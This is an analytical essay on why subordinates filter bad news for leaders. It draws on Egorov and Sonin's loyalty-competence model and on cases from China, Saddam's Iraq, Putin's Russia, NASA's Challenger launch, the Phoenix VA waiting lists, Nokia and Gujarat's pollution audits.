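| | Accurate adviser (*θ* = 0.9) | Weak adviser (*θ* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ruler falls | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Chance that he takes precautions | 6.5% | 41.8% |
| His average loss if falling costs him 30 | 5.30 | 6.76 |
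| His average loss if falling costs him 60 | 9.95 | 9.34 |

If the ruler loses 30 by falling from power, he does better with the accurate adviser. If he loses 60, he prefers the weak one, because avoiding betrayal is then worth taking many unnecessary precautions.

In this example the weak adviser leads the ruler to the wrong policy 39 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the accurate one. But about four in five of those mistakes are needless precautions, and the ruler is less likely to fall. Egorov and Sonin write that choosing less competent subordinates ultimately makes a fatal mistake more likely. Within a single round of their model, however, it makes one less likely, since a ruler accepts worse advice only because it makes him safer. Their explanation of disastrous wars needs a further assumption, that people whom a ruler chose because they were poor judges of plots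 at home will also give him poor advice about other things, such as a foreign army. This is plausible, but they describe it without modelling it.

### Why past repression raises the cost of losing

How much a ruler fears losing power depends partly on what he did to earlier rivals. In the model, the winner of each struggle decides whether to execute the loser. An execution can delay the next challenge, because a dead rival can't come back and a new one may not appear at once. But if the winner later loses to someone else, the new ruler will execute him, because a man who has killed before would probably do so again if he regained power. A ruler who has executed a rival could therefore lose his life as well as his office. In the example, his loss from being overthrown might rise from 30 to 60, and he would replace his accurate adviser with a weak one.

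A repressive ruler also has little reason to stop executing people. His reputation can't get any worse, so each further execution helps him stay in power longer without damaging it. Egorov and Sonin find that the more effectively repression keeps challengers away, the less competent a repressive ruler's advisers will be.

In the model, a pattern in which every winner executes every loser can always sustain itself, because a ruler who expects to die if he loses, whatever he has done, gains nothing by sparing his rivals. Under some conditions, a peaceful pattern is also possible, in which losers survive and may return to power. This often happened in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once. Rulers who expect to survive defeat have less to fear from an able adviser. Two countries with identical institutions could therefore end up with very different advisers,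 depending on what their politicians expect of one another. In some versions of the model, a chain of executions ends by luck, when a ruler with a reputation for killing dies naturally and neither his successor nor the next challenger has killed anyone.

A ruler can ease the trade-off between loyalty and ability by appointing a council. Each member who thinks of betraying him has to wonder whether the others will go along, so the ruler can risk appointing abler people. Even with a council, though, he appoints less able people when he has more to lose.

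Many political scientists explain the bad decisions of old dictatorships more simply, by saying that rulers gather power until nobody can stop them. Egorov and Sonin see their theory as adding to this one, but theirs implies that the able advisers have gone, whereas a ruler who has merely become too powerful may still have able advisers and ignore them.

### Promotions in China

Egorov and Sonin cite five studies as confirming the trade-off, four of them about China. Mattingly (2022) assembled the largest dataset, covering the careers of 1,231 senior Chinese officers, for *How the Party Commands the Gun*. He mainly analysed the 674 who served between 1978 and 2019. He counted an officer as tied to a top leader if the two had held posts in the same military region at the same time, and treated combat experience and formal training as signs of competence.

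Chinese leaders generally wanted generals with both personal ties to them and combat experience. A tie to a top leader raised an officer's chance of joining the party's Central Committee by 19 percentage points, and combat experience raised it by 31. The balance between the two shifted with the kind of threat the leaders faced. Normally, 21 per cent of the generals on the Central Committee had ties to a top leader. This rose to 39 per cent around the protests and leadership splits of the late 1980s and again around 2012, when the politician Bo Xilai made a bid for power. During the tension with the United States over Taiwan in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 per cent.

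The result for domestic threats rests on only two episodes and depends on how a threat is defined. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced Mattingly's main findings from his data. But when they used other data to decide which periods were threatening, the effect of domestic threats changed in size and direction. The results for foreign threats held up better. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, questions the quality of their data and argues that identifying a threat takes detailed knowledge of the country, though he accepts that threat is hard to measure. His figures show that leaders promoted more officers with ties, but not that these officers were worse at their jobs.

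Among civilians, loyalty and competence may not conflict. *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2014) studied the leaders of China's provinces from 1993 to 2009. It counted a leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the party or government as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership group. On average, 7 per cent of provincial leaders won promotion. Provincial economic growth one standard deviation faster raised connected leaders' chances by 5.3 percentage points more than it raised unconnected leaders' chances. Leaders whose provinces grew slowly were unlikely to rise whatever their connections.

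Jia and colleagues suggest that a shared past makes subordinates loyal, so those at the top can promote able people without fearing them. The pattern was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron and so less of a rival. This is evidence that rulers worry about able subordinates but can find some who are both able and loyal. However, local officials had reason to inflate growth figures, so some of the apparent competence may be skill at exaggeration.

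Mao's Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 is the clearest case of a ruler replacing able people with worse ones. In *Mao's last revolution*, Bai and Zhou (2019) used the biographies of Central Committee members from 1945 to 1982 and found that Mao purged competent members and replaced them with mediocre ones. Capable young members were especially at risk, possibly because a later ruler might want to employ them. Bai and Zhou think Mao could do without competence because the new regime had become secure, whereas in Egorov and Sonin's model a ruler gives up competence because he has more to fear.

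Rulers may also keep out people with the means to overthrow them, however competent those people are. In *Networks of coercion*, Jost and Mattingly (2025) mapped the postings of 34,140 Chinese officers between 1927 and 2014. Civilian politicians with strong ties to the army were more likely than other civilian politicians to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Standing Committee, particularly if they were outside the leader's circle.

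A purge can come from strength rather than fear. An essay in the Journal of Democracy argues that Xi Jinping's recent purge of the military, which brought down the powerful general Zhang Youxia, shows that he can dispose of anyone, however loyal or competent. The purge could still leave him with worse advice, since the remaining officers will have noticed that neither loyalty nor competence protected Zhang.

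### What Saddam Hussein's commanders told him

After overthrowing Saddam Hussein in 2003, the Americans held thousands of Iraqi documents, recordings of his private meetings, and many of his generals and ministers. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a two-year study for the US military, used these records and dozens of interviews to reconstruct how he had prepared for the war.

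Saddam had given his rivals reason to kill him if he lost power. In July 1979, within weeks of taking over, he had his aides name 66 senior members of the ruling Ba'ath party as traitors, and he had them all executed. In 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly, he asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. According to one of the minister's relatives, who later held high office, Saddam had the minister killed and sent the pieces of his body to his wife. The other ministers then all agreed that Saddam should stay.

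Saddam Hussein chose military commanders mainly for loyalty and family ties. Retirement was the best that most competent commanders could hope for. Because a training exercise could turn into a coup, he restricted the movement of units and even social contact between senior officers. After the Shi'a and Kurdish uprisings of 1991, he gave the army three priorities, in this order: protecting the regime, dealing with Iraq's neighbours, and resisting another American-led attack.

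This looks much like Egorov and Sonin's theory, but the timing fits less well. Saddam had preferred obedience to competence since the Ba'ath party took power in 1968, because an army coup had overthrown its first government in 1963. His preference therefore didn't depend on a record of killing rivals. During the war with Iran, when the threat was foreign, he also built up the Republican Guard, which became known in the region for its competence. Mattingly found a similar pattern in China, where leaders wanted experienced officers when they faced foreign threats.

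Some able people remained. In December 1995, General Raad Hamdani told Saddam, in front of most of the military leadership, that Iraq could not match American air power and should turn its heavy army into light infantry for a guerrilla war. Saddam called him a mental hostage of American thinking. By Hamdani's account, two other speakers who had planned to say something similar changed their reports. Two days later, the air force was due to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of spare parts and training. It reported instead that its capability would increase.

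Yet Hamdani went on to command a corps of the Republican Guard. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, lost his post after he warned Saddam in September 1990 that Iraq would lose a war over Kuwait, but he survived and later described the warning. In 1994 some divisional commanders cautioned Saddam against invading Kuwait again, and the most outspoken of them was only warned not to read so much. Saddam still had competent officers, and a few of them told him the truth. He ignored them, which fits the simpler theory of a ruler whom nobody can stop.

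Most officers kept quiet because they had heard what could happen to those who spoke up. In one story, a brigadier general spent over a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. Saddam's family and staff also filtered what he heard. In December 2002 several Republican Guard commanders decided to tell him how unprepared their forces were, but his personal secretary met them beforehand and told them, "You must make him happy," and they lied again. When Hamdani objected that the plan for defending Baghdad was unworkable, Saddam's son Qusay replied that his father had already approved it.

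Rewards also distorted reports. Saddam gave money and cars to people who promised him new weapons, so poorly paid professors exaggerated their results. Shortly before the invasion, he ordered his weapons agency to supply a young hacker who claimed he could infect American satellites with a virus.

Once the fighting began, commanders at the front reported one success after another. When the information minister, whom Western reporters nicknamed "Baghdad Bob", denied that American troops were in the capital, he was largely repeating what Iraq's leaders were hearing. A Ba'ath militia commander who met an American tank in central Baghdad later said he had not known that any were near the city.

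Much of this evidence comes from interviews that captured Iraqis gave to the Americans. "Iraqi Perspectives Project", an *Asharq Al-Awsat* article about the study, notes that some of them seem to have said what they thought the Americans wanted to hear, perhaps hoping for lighter punishment. Generals also had an obvious interest in blaming Saddam for the defeat. The article still finds the interviews consistent enough to trust the general picture.

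The recordings are stronger evidence, because Saddam made them without expecting the Americans to hear them, and they suggest that much of his misunderstanding of America was his own doing. In the autumn of 1990 he told his advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to analyse America from newspapers and political commentary. He said he would do it himself because "that is my specialty". He believed that Americans could not bear casualties, since they had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 men, while Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. He later saw the same reluctance in their decisions to stop short of Baghdad in 1991 and to leave Somalia after 19 deaths. He therefore thought it almost inconceivable that they would invade to overthrow him.

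Better advisers might not have changed Saddam's mind, and some of them were also wrong. The few senior officers who expected a ground invasion thought a long bombing campaign would come first, as it had in 1991, and the simultaneous attack surprised them. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis also doubts that listening to Hamdani would have saved the regime. His plan to fight in the cities would probably have killed more of the invaders, but the gap between the two armies was too great. Saddam had organised his forces to prevent a coup, and none removed him, but he lost power to an invasion, which he had ranked as the third most serious danger.

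### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The title of Egorov and Sonin's paper refers to Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine on 24 February 2022, although they say they are not offering a theory of war. The evidence on Russia is much thinner than that on Iraq because no comparable collection of internal Russian records is public.

Putin's appointments are the best documented part of this case. Over about 25 years he came to rely less on professional officials and more on people he had known personally. He gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, according to two books cited by Egorov and Sonin, the more recent a 2025 investigation by the journalists Roman Badanin and Mikhail Rubin. This suggests that he valued loyalty, but it doesn't show what anyone told him about Ukraine. Egorov and Sonin don't measure whether his advisers became less competent as repression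 increased, so the case illustrates their theory without testing it.

Russian television showed some of the deference around Vladimir Putin. Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he asked his senior officials one by one whether Russia should recognise two breakaway Ukrainian regions. When the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, stumbled over his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly. All the officials supported recognition. But this was a public performance, and they might have been franker in private.

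Claims that frightened advisers misled Putin come largely from foreign intelligence. On 30 March 2022 the White House said that his advisers were misinforming him about the army's poor performance because they were too afraid to tell him the truth, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, soon said much the same. Neither government published its evidence. Both were helping Ukraine and would have gained from creating distrust in Moscow. Their claims also concerned what Putin was told during the war, so they reveal little about the advice he received before he started it.

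Press accounts do cover the period before the invasion. Egorov and Sonin write of "a mass of anecdotal evidence" that intelligence and decision-making at the top had failed, and cite articles from 2022 and 2023 that portray Putin as isolated and distrustful. Many such accounts rely on anonymous sources, and later events have cast doubt on some of them. In March 2022 reports spread that Putin had detained Sergei Beseda, whose branch of the FSB, the security service, had been responsible for intelligence on Ukraine. In March 2025 Beseda represented Russia in talks with the United States in Riyadh. He may have lost Putin's favour and regained it, but the story that Putin punished the man who misled him now looks doubtful, or at least incomplete.

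Putin's convictions could explain much of the decision. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. A ruler who believed this might expect little resistance even if his intelligence services had warned him of it. Egorov and Sonin themselves cite research by David Gioe and Marina Miron suggesting that before the invasion he ignored public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported him. If so, experts were still giving him good advice, as Hamdani had given Saddam. The effects of a ruler's convictions are also hard to separate from the effects of his appointments, because a ruler who is certain he is right may sincerely think that officials who agree with him are more competent.

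Many foreign analysts were also wrong about Ukraine, but not all of their mistakes excuse Putin's. Most of those who weighed the likely consequences of an invasion thought he was bluffing, because a war would be ruinous for both sides. They misjudged his intentions but foresaw the damage without secret information, which he apparently failed to do. American officials predicted the invasion, but many made a mistake closer to Putin's and expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had no reason to fear him, so a competent and honest Russian adviser could also have underestimated how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

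## Filtering in agencies and companies where the threat is to careers

Engineers, hospital clerks and managers at a telephone company have much less to fear from speaking up than Saddam Hussein's officers, who risked prison or death. But by the depot manager's calculation, even a small penalty for honesty gives people reason to filter their reports if hardly anybody checks them. Suppose honesty would lose the manager a bonus worth 1 and a discovered lie would lose him a job worth 30. If the chance of discovery is one in fifty, his average loss from lying is 0.6, which is less than the bonus, so he lies.

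### The Challenger estimates and the O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA, the American space agency, could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

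Feynman thought the engineers were much closer to the true risk. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman considered a failure rate of 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs and thought great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets carried no crew, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

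The shuttle's flight record could not show which estimate was right. It had flown 24 times without a loss, which would happen 79 per cent of the time even if the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight (0.99²⁴). Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have given the managers' figure a probability of only 56 per cent after those 24 flights, and about 0.1 per cent after the loss of Challenger.

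Engineers also disagreed with one another about the risk. For the main engines alone, NASA's managers again estimated it at 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300 and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, so some engineers were also very optimistic about their own product.

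Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the agency funded, in which case NASA was filtering what it told Congress. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. He did not choose between them, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reported that in June 1986 he was still saying NASA had either misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense.

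Warnings about the O-rings did get partway up the hierarchy. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice-president for engineering that a failed joint could kill the crew. In August NASA's headquarters received a briefing on the damage hot gas had done to the rings on earlier flights. The flights continued, though the presidential commission later judged the briefing detailed enough to have required action before the next launch.

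The last warning before the Challenger launch stopped at a lower level of the hierarchy. The evening before, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised by teleconference against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. Managers at Marshall, who oversaw the boosters, attacked their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, and one told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. The senior officials who gave the final approval did not hear about the engineers' objection until after the accident. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to please a major customer.

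The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed much of this account in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had together come to accept the damage. Whenever a ring came back eroded, engineers at Thiokol and Marshall analysed it, decided the joint still had a margin of safety and recommended flying again, so the next eroded ring looked normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her view the managers were following NASA's rules, even when they did not tell their superiors about the teleconference, because they thought they had settled the disagreement at their own level. The engineers' argument that night was also weak by the standards they all normally used. They could not say at what temperature the seal would fail, and gas had leaked past a ring on a warm day too.

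Feynman's appendix partly supports her. Before Challenger flew, officials noted that gas on an earlier flight had eroded a ring to a depth of only a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when somebody cut it one full radius deep, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor. He found similar reasoning about the main engines. The original rule seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA planned to use such an engine. NASA later stopped testing whole engines this way and applied the rule to separate parts. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA allowed them to run for as long as the earliest blades in which inspectors had found cracks,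 and some people argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. Feynman wrote that the people making these arguments "fooled themselves". They were not hiding the damage, and anyone who read the flight reviews could follow their reasoning.

Vaughan's account explains the years of flying with damaged seals better than concealment does, because headquarters knew about the damage. It is less complete for the evening before the launch. By then several engineers thought the launch unsafe, and their objection did not reach the officials who could have stopped it. Fear may have had little to do with the engineers' silence at the end of the call, since they had already made their case to everyone listening and lost.

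NASA's flight software group worked differently. After programmers had checked the shuttle's software, a separate team looked for mistakes as a suspicious customer would. Feynman wrote that this team had found unexpected errors only about six times, and that each time people closely studied how the error had arisen. He saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found in the work on the boosters and engines. The programmers and the booster managers worked in the same shuttle programme, so NASA's budget and schedule cannot fully explain the difference. The separate team's checks may explain much of it, although software is also much easier to test repeatedly than a rocket. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they were expensive and the shuttle had flown for years.

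### The Phoenix waiting lists

In the early 2010s the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, wanted new patients to see a doctor within 14 days. It counted a patient's wait from the day a clerk created an appointment or added the patient to an official electronic waiting list. If a veteran's name sat on a sheet of paper for 100 days before a clerk booked a visit for ten days later, the department recorded a wait of ten days.

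This happened on a large scale at the VA's hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. Investigators went back to patients' records to find when each patient had first asked for care. The VA Office of Inspector General published the first results in an interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), and more in August in *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). The table compares what Phoenix reported with what the investigators found.

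| Primary care at Phoenix | Reported | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 226 new patients, financial year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share of those patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |

At least a quarter of the 226 patients had received other care from the hospital, for example in the emergency room. The figures also leave out everyone who was still waiting.

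In April 2014 about 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list. The VA Office of Inspector General found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it, most of them on unofficial lists, many of which were just piles of paper. From February 2013 staff on the hospital's telephone helpline no longer booked new patients. They printed a screenshot of each caller's details, and other clerks were supposed to collect the printouts and enter the names. One clerk had about 200 printouts. In another clinic a new employee found three-month-old referrals in a departed colleague's drawer. Because the printouts contained personal information, staff destroyed them after entering the names, so investigators couldn't establish whether everyone on them had received an appointment.

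Clerks used another method for existing patients, whose wait was measured from the date they wanted to be seen. A clerk would find the next free appointment, ask whether it suited the patient, leave the booking program and then enter that date as the one the patient had wanted, so the recorded wait was zero days. Investigators asked 40 schedulers and supervisors about this, and only ten said they entered the date the patient had requested. Supervisors also circulated a report of appointments with waits over 14 days, and 11 of the 34 staff who knew of the report said they "fixed" these appointments or had instructions to do so.

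Not all of this was deception. Only about half of the schedulers had completed their training, and roughly three clerks had to enter most of the new patients. A data fault also caused the national system to show fewer than 300 of the 1,400 people on the official list. Christopher Burke, the head of primary care, also suspected muddle. In February 2014 he asked how half of new patients could be seen within 14 days when the official list of people who could not get an appointment within 90 days had over 1,000 names on it. He guessed that clerks were so slow that they filled only the next month's appointments and left later ones empty. When they began working through the list faster, the improvement lowered the hospital's score, with the share of patients seen within 14 days falling from 50 to 35 per cent.

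But the people in charge had good reason to doubt the figures. Regional reviewers had found that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules in January 2012 and again in May 2013. In July 2013 an analyst objected that the hospital was announcing "extraordinary progress" while veterans waited weeks for anyone to create an appointment, and her message reached the director, Sharon Helman. Participants in an ethics meeting then recommended publishing the number of people on the official list beside the successes, but the hospital did not. When a doctor in Hawaii asked in March 2014 how Phoenix had cut its waits from 238 days to seven, Burke wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

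Helman had made access her "Wildly Important Goal" and put up posters showing which clinics met it. In her 2013 self-assessment she claimed the 50 and 86 per cent figures as achievements. She received an $8,495 award and a 1.5 per cent pay rise, but the VA later cancelled both. Doctors' performance pay also depended partly on access. These rewards were modest. The VA Office of Inspector General (2017), in a later summary of its joint investigation with the FBI, calculated that access measures made up about 8 per cent of Helman's rating that year and 10 per cent the year before. If the award had followed those weights exactly, access would have accounted for about $680 of it. Her salary was $170,000. She had staked her public reputation on the goal, so she may have cared about it for reasons other than money.

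The evidence of fear is mixed. Some schedulers said they changed dates because of pressure to meet the goals. When one doctor protested that her clinic lacked the staff to take more patients, the chief of medical services replied that there could be "no reprieves". Twenty-six current and former employees complained of bullying, reprisals, fear for their jobs or similar problems, but investigators could not substantiate the complaints, most of which were second-hand. In a recording from April 2012, Helman urges supervisors to be ethical and to tell her if anyone was turning veterans away. The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed more than a million emails and files, which showed no intentional misconduct over the waiting list or the performance measures. Clerks could produce false figures without conspiring, because each only had to follow local practice, which some had learned as the proper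 way to do the job.

Headquarters in Washington could also have known. In 2010 a senior official circulated a list of scheduling tricks, including several that Phoenix later used. Between 2005 and May 2014 the inspector general published 18 reports on delays and poor scheduling. Hospital directors were supposed to certify each year that they followed the rules, but headquarters waived the requirement in May 2013. According to an official who was present, it did so because directors did not want to sign something that the inspector general might later find to be false.

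The practices became a national scandal only after two doctors took their complaints outside the hospital and Congress held a hearing in April 2014. VA Secretary Eric Shinseki resigned two days after the interim report, according to HMP Global Learning Network. One complaint was that 40 veterans had died while waiting. Investigators examined 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but they could not show conclusively that delay had caused the deaths.

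### Nokia's two fears

At the end of 2007 the Finnish company Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold worldwide. By 2010 its share was a third and falling, and in 2013 Microsoft agreed to buy its phone business. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) attribute part of the decline to fear. They conducted 76 interviews, mostly with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers.

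Nokia's top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders. They knew of Apple's iPhone about a year before it went on sale and had ordered a touch-screen phone in response. One said he was frightened to learn that the iPhone would run an operating system based on the one in Apple's computers, because Apple had been developing such software for decades. Nokia's own system, Symbian, was old and hard to work with, and its replacement was years away. But he couldn't say so publicly, because he feared that Symbian phones would stop selling and that employees would lose faith in them. Another said that an executive who missed his quarterly targets would soon lose his job.

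Middle managers at Nokia feared their superiors. A consultant described a chairman who shouted at people "at the top of his lungs", and one manager recalled an executive pounding a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off. The company reorganised often, and some middle managers had to reapply for their own jobs in a country with few other employers of Nokia's standing. Middle managers also feared one another, because a manager who exposed a colleague's delay could expect the colleague to expose his. Few worried about Apple, and several thought the iPhone was a bad phone because the first model lacked the faster 3G connection.

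Each group's fear made the other's worse. Top managers pressed for new phones quickly but did not explain how serious the threat was, so middle managers felt the pressure without knowing the reason. They promised what their superiors wanted and concealed the delays. One middle manager said a supervisor told people to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. Top managers concluded that the software was nearly ready and asked for even more phones. Software teams took shortcuts to produce them, which made Symbian harder to repair. One top manager recalled that products came out a year or two late but "in conversations" were always one or two months away. As a result, nobody started an improvement that would take six months.

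Fear of blame could delay bad news even when everybody knew it would come out. One software manager said his unit kept quiet about its delay because it expected another unit to miss the deadline first. It could then take an extra six weeks without taking the blame. If both units reasoned like this, top management would hear from neither until the deadline was close.

Promotion decisions also filtered what superiors heard, much as they did for Stalin and Saddam Hussein. A software executive who said the demands were impossible lost some of his responsibilities, because there was "always some lunatic" who promised to meet them. One manager, who had already made millions, felt free to contradict his superiors, but they sidelined him.

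Nokia's leaders were poorly placed to check what they heard because, by their own account, they had no real software expertise. A competent engineer could have tried a prototype and seen how much work remained. Vuori and Huy contrast Nokia's leaders with Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, who also feared his competitors and frightened his staff. But Jobs spent part of every day for six months working on the iPhone's display, so his subordinates could not easily mislead him about it. As at NASA, the comparison suggests that leaders' ability to check what they are told can matter more than how frightened their subordinates are.

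The interviews took place between November 2012 and February 2014, when everyone knew the outcome. Middle managers could blame their silence on fear, and top managers could blame their decisions on being misled by subordinates. To limit this problem, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events, pressed for specific occasions instead of general impressions, and looked for records from the time, such as a 2007 newspaper article reporting that fear was driving Nokia's employees to join unions. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers and asked for objections. Only 37 replied, and all but three confirmed the main findings, but managers who disagreed may not have bothered to answer.

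The records are also better evidence that people were afraid than of what their fear caused. Nokia had serious technical and organisational problems. It ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, each of which could demand its own changes to Symbian, and the changes piled up until engineers could no longer maintain them. The market had also turned against the established manufacturers. Between 2007 and 2010 Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14 to 2 per cent and Sony Ericsson's from 9 to 3, while Nokia's fell from 38 to 29. Samsung, which adopted Google's Android system, grew. Something other than fear must explain much of this trend, unless managers at all three declining companies were similarly afraid.

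An article on Paul Writer, apparently by Vuori and Huy, rejects the explanations that Nokia was technically inferior to Apple, that it was complacent and that its leaders did not see the iPhone coming. Their interviews support only the last of these rejections, and they also describe an antiquated operating system and middle managers who believed that their products were the best. The article goes further than their study, in which Vuori and Huy say that fear was not the only cause.

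Accurate reports might still have helped. In 2011 a new chief executive gave up on Nokia's own software and made an agreement with Microsoft. If his predecessors had known in 2008 that Symbian was beyond repair, they could have looked for an outside system three years earlier. It is less clear that they would have, since one of them called that alternative "horrible" and admitted that this was a reason for believing the optimistic reports.

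### How the cases compare

| | What honesty could cost | A possible check | From early evidence to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | A customer's goodwill, a delayed launch | Independent review of the damaged rings | About four years, from the first eroded ring in flight (1981) to the accident |
| Phoenix | A poor appraisal, a small bonus, a supervisor's displeasure | Comparing bookings with patients' records | Over two years, from the first regional review (2012) to the interim report |
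| Nokia | A project, a promotion or a job | Having a software expert test the prototypes | About three years, from the order for a touch screen (2006) to a failed flagship phone (2009) |

Nobody in these cases faced prison for reporting bad news, yet false or incomplete pictures still lasted for years. The largest career threats were probably at Nokia, but three cases cannot show whether discovery takes longer when people are more afraid. The visibility of the failure seems to have mattered more. Challenger broke apart on live television, and customers could tell that Nokia's new phone didn't work. At Phoenix the harm was spread across thousands of patients, none of whom could see the whole list. Regional reviewers twice found broken rules there, but their findings had little effect until outsiders intervened. The VA's leaders had a way to check and made little use of it, like the Chinese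 provincial officials who could have found the missing complaints with a search engine.

These cases were studied only because something went wrong, so they also can't show how common filtering is. Suppose that 90 of every 100 large organisations filter bad news and that this does no harm. About 90 of every 100 failures would still have a history of filtering, and each inquiry into one of them would find the suppressed warning and might blame the filtering. To learn whether filtering causes failure, researchers would have to look just as closely at organisations that succeeded, and count the warnings that proved mistaken, such as objections to launches that went well. Inquiries into disasters rarely do either. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) examines a change that Nokia carried through, its move from phones to network equipment, but that is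 one more case from the same company.

The VA scandal led to something closer to a count, because in May and June 2014 the department audited its hospitals and clinics nationwide, whether or not anyone had complained about them. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, 13 per cent of the schedulers interviewed said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted, and at 76 per cent of facilities at least one scheduler said so. The true figures could be higher, because the audit was hurried and the department was examining itself, or lower, because some schedulers may have misunderstood a confusing rule. Even so, the practice was clearly not confined to Phoenix.

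## Independent channels, audits and protected reporting

The Department of Veterans Affairs carried out the 2014 audit of its waiting lists itself. An organisation that wants a better check can bring in an outsider, but an outsider may also have reason to please the people he is checking.

### Who pays the checker

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The board could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose his licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

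Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements, since doing so at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors had good reason to lie, because reporting a violation risked losing a client and inventing a reading was unlikely to be caught.

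In 2009 the researchers and the board changed these incentives for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. Auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, but in the second their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

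Late in the second year, engineers also checked some of the plants still under the old system. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants combined.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors reported airborne particles at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit for 73 per cent of plants, while the engineers found only 19 per cent of plants in that range. A reading just below the limit attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one. The new system reduced this bunching, but auditors still put 39 per cent of plants in that range, compared with the 14 per cent that engineers found there.

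Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed that year. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors can take higher pay and keep inventing readings if nobody checks their work. Even with occasional checks by engineers, they will profit from a reputation for leniency if plants can still choose them.

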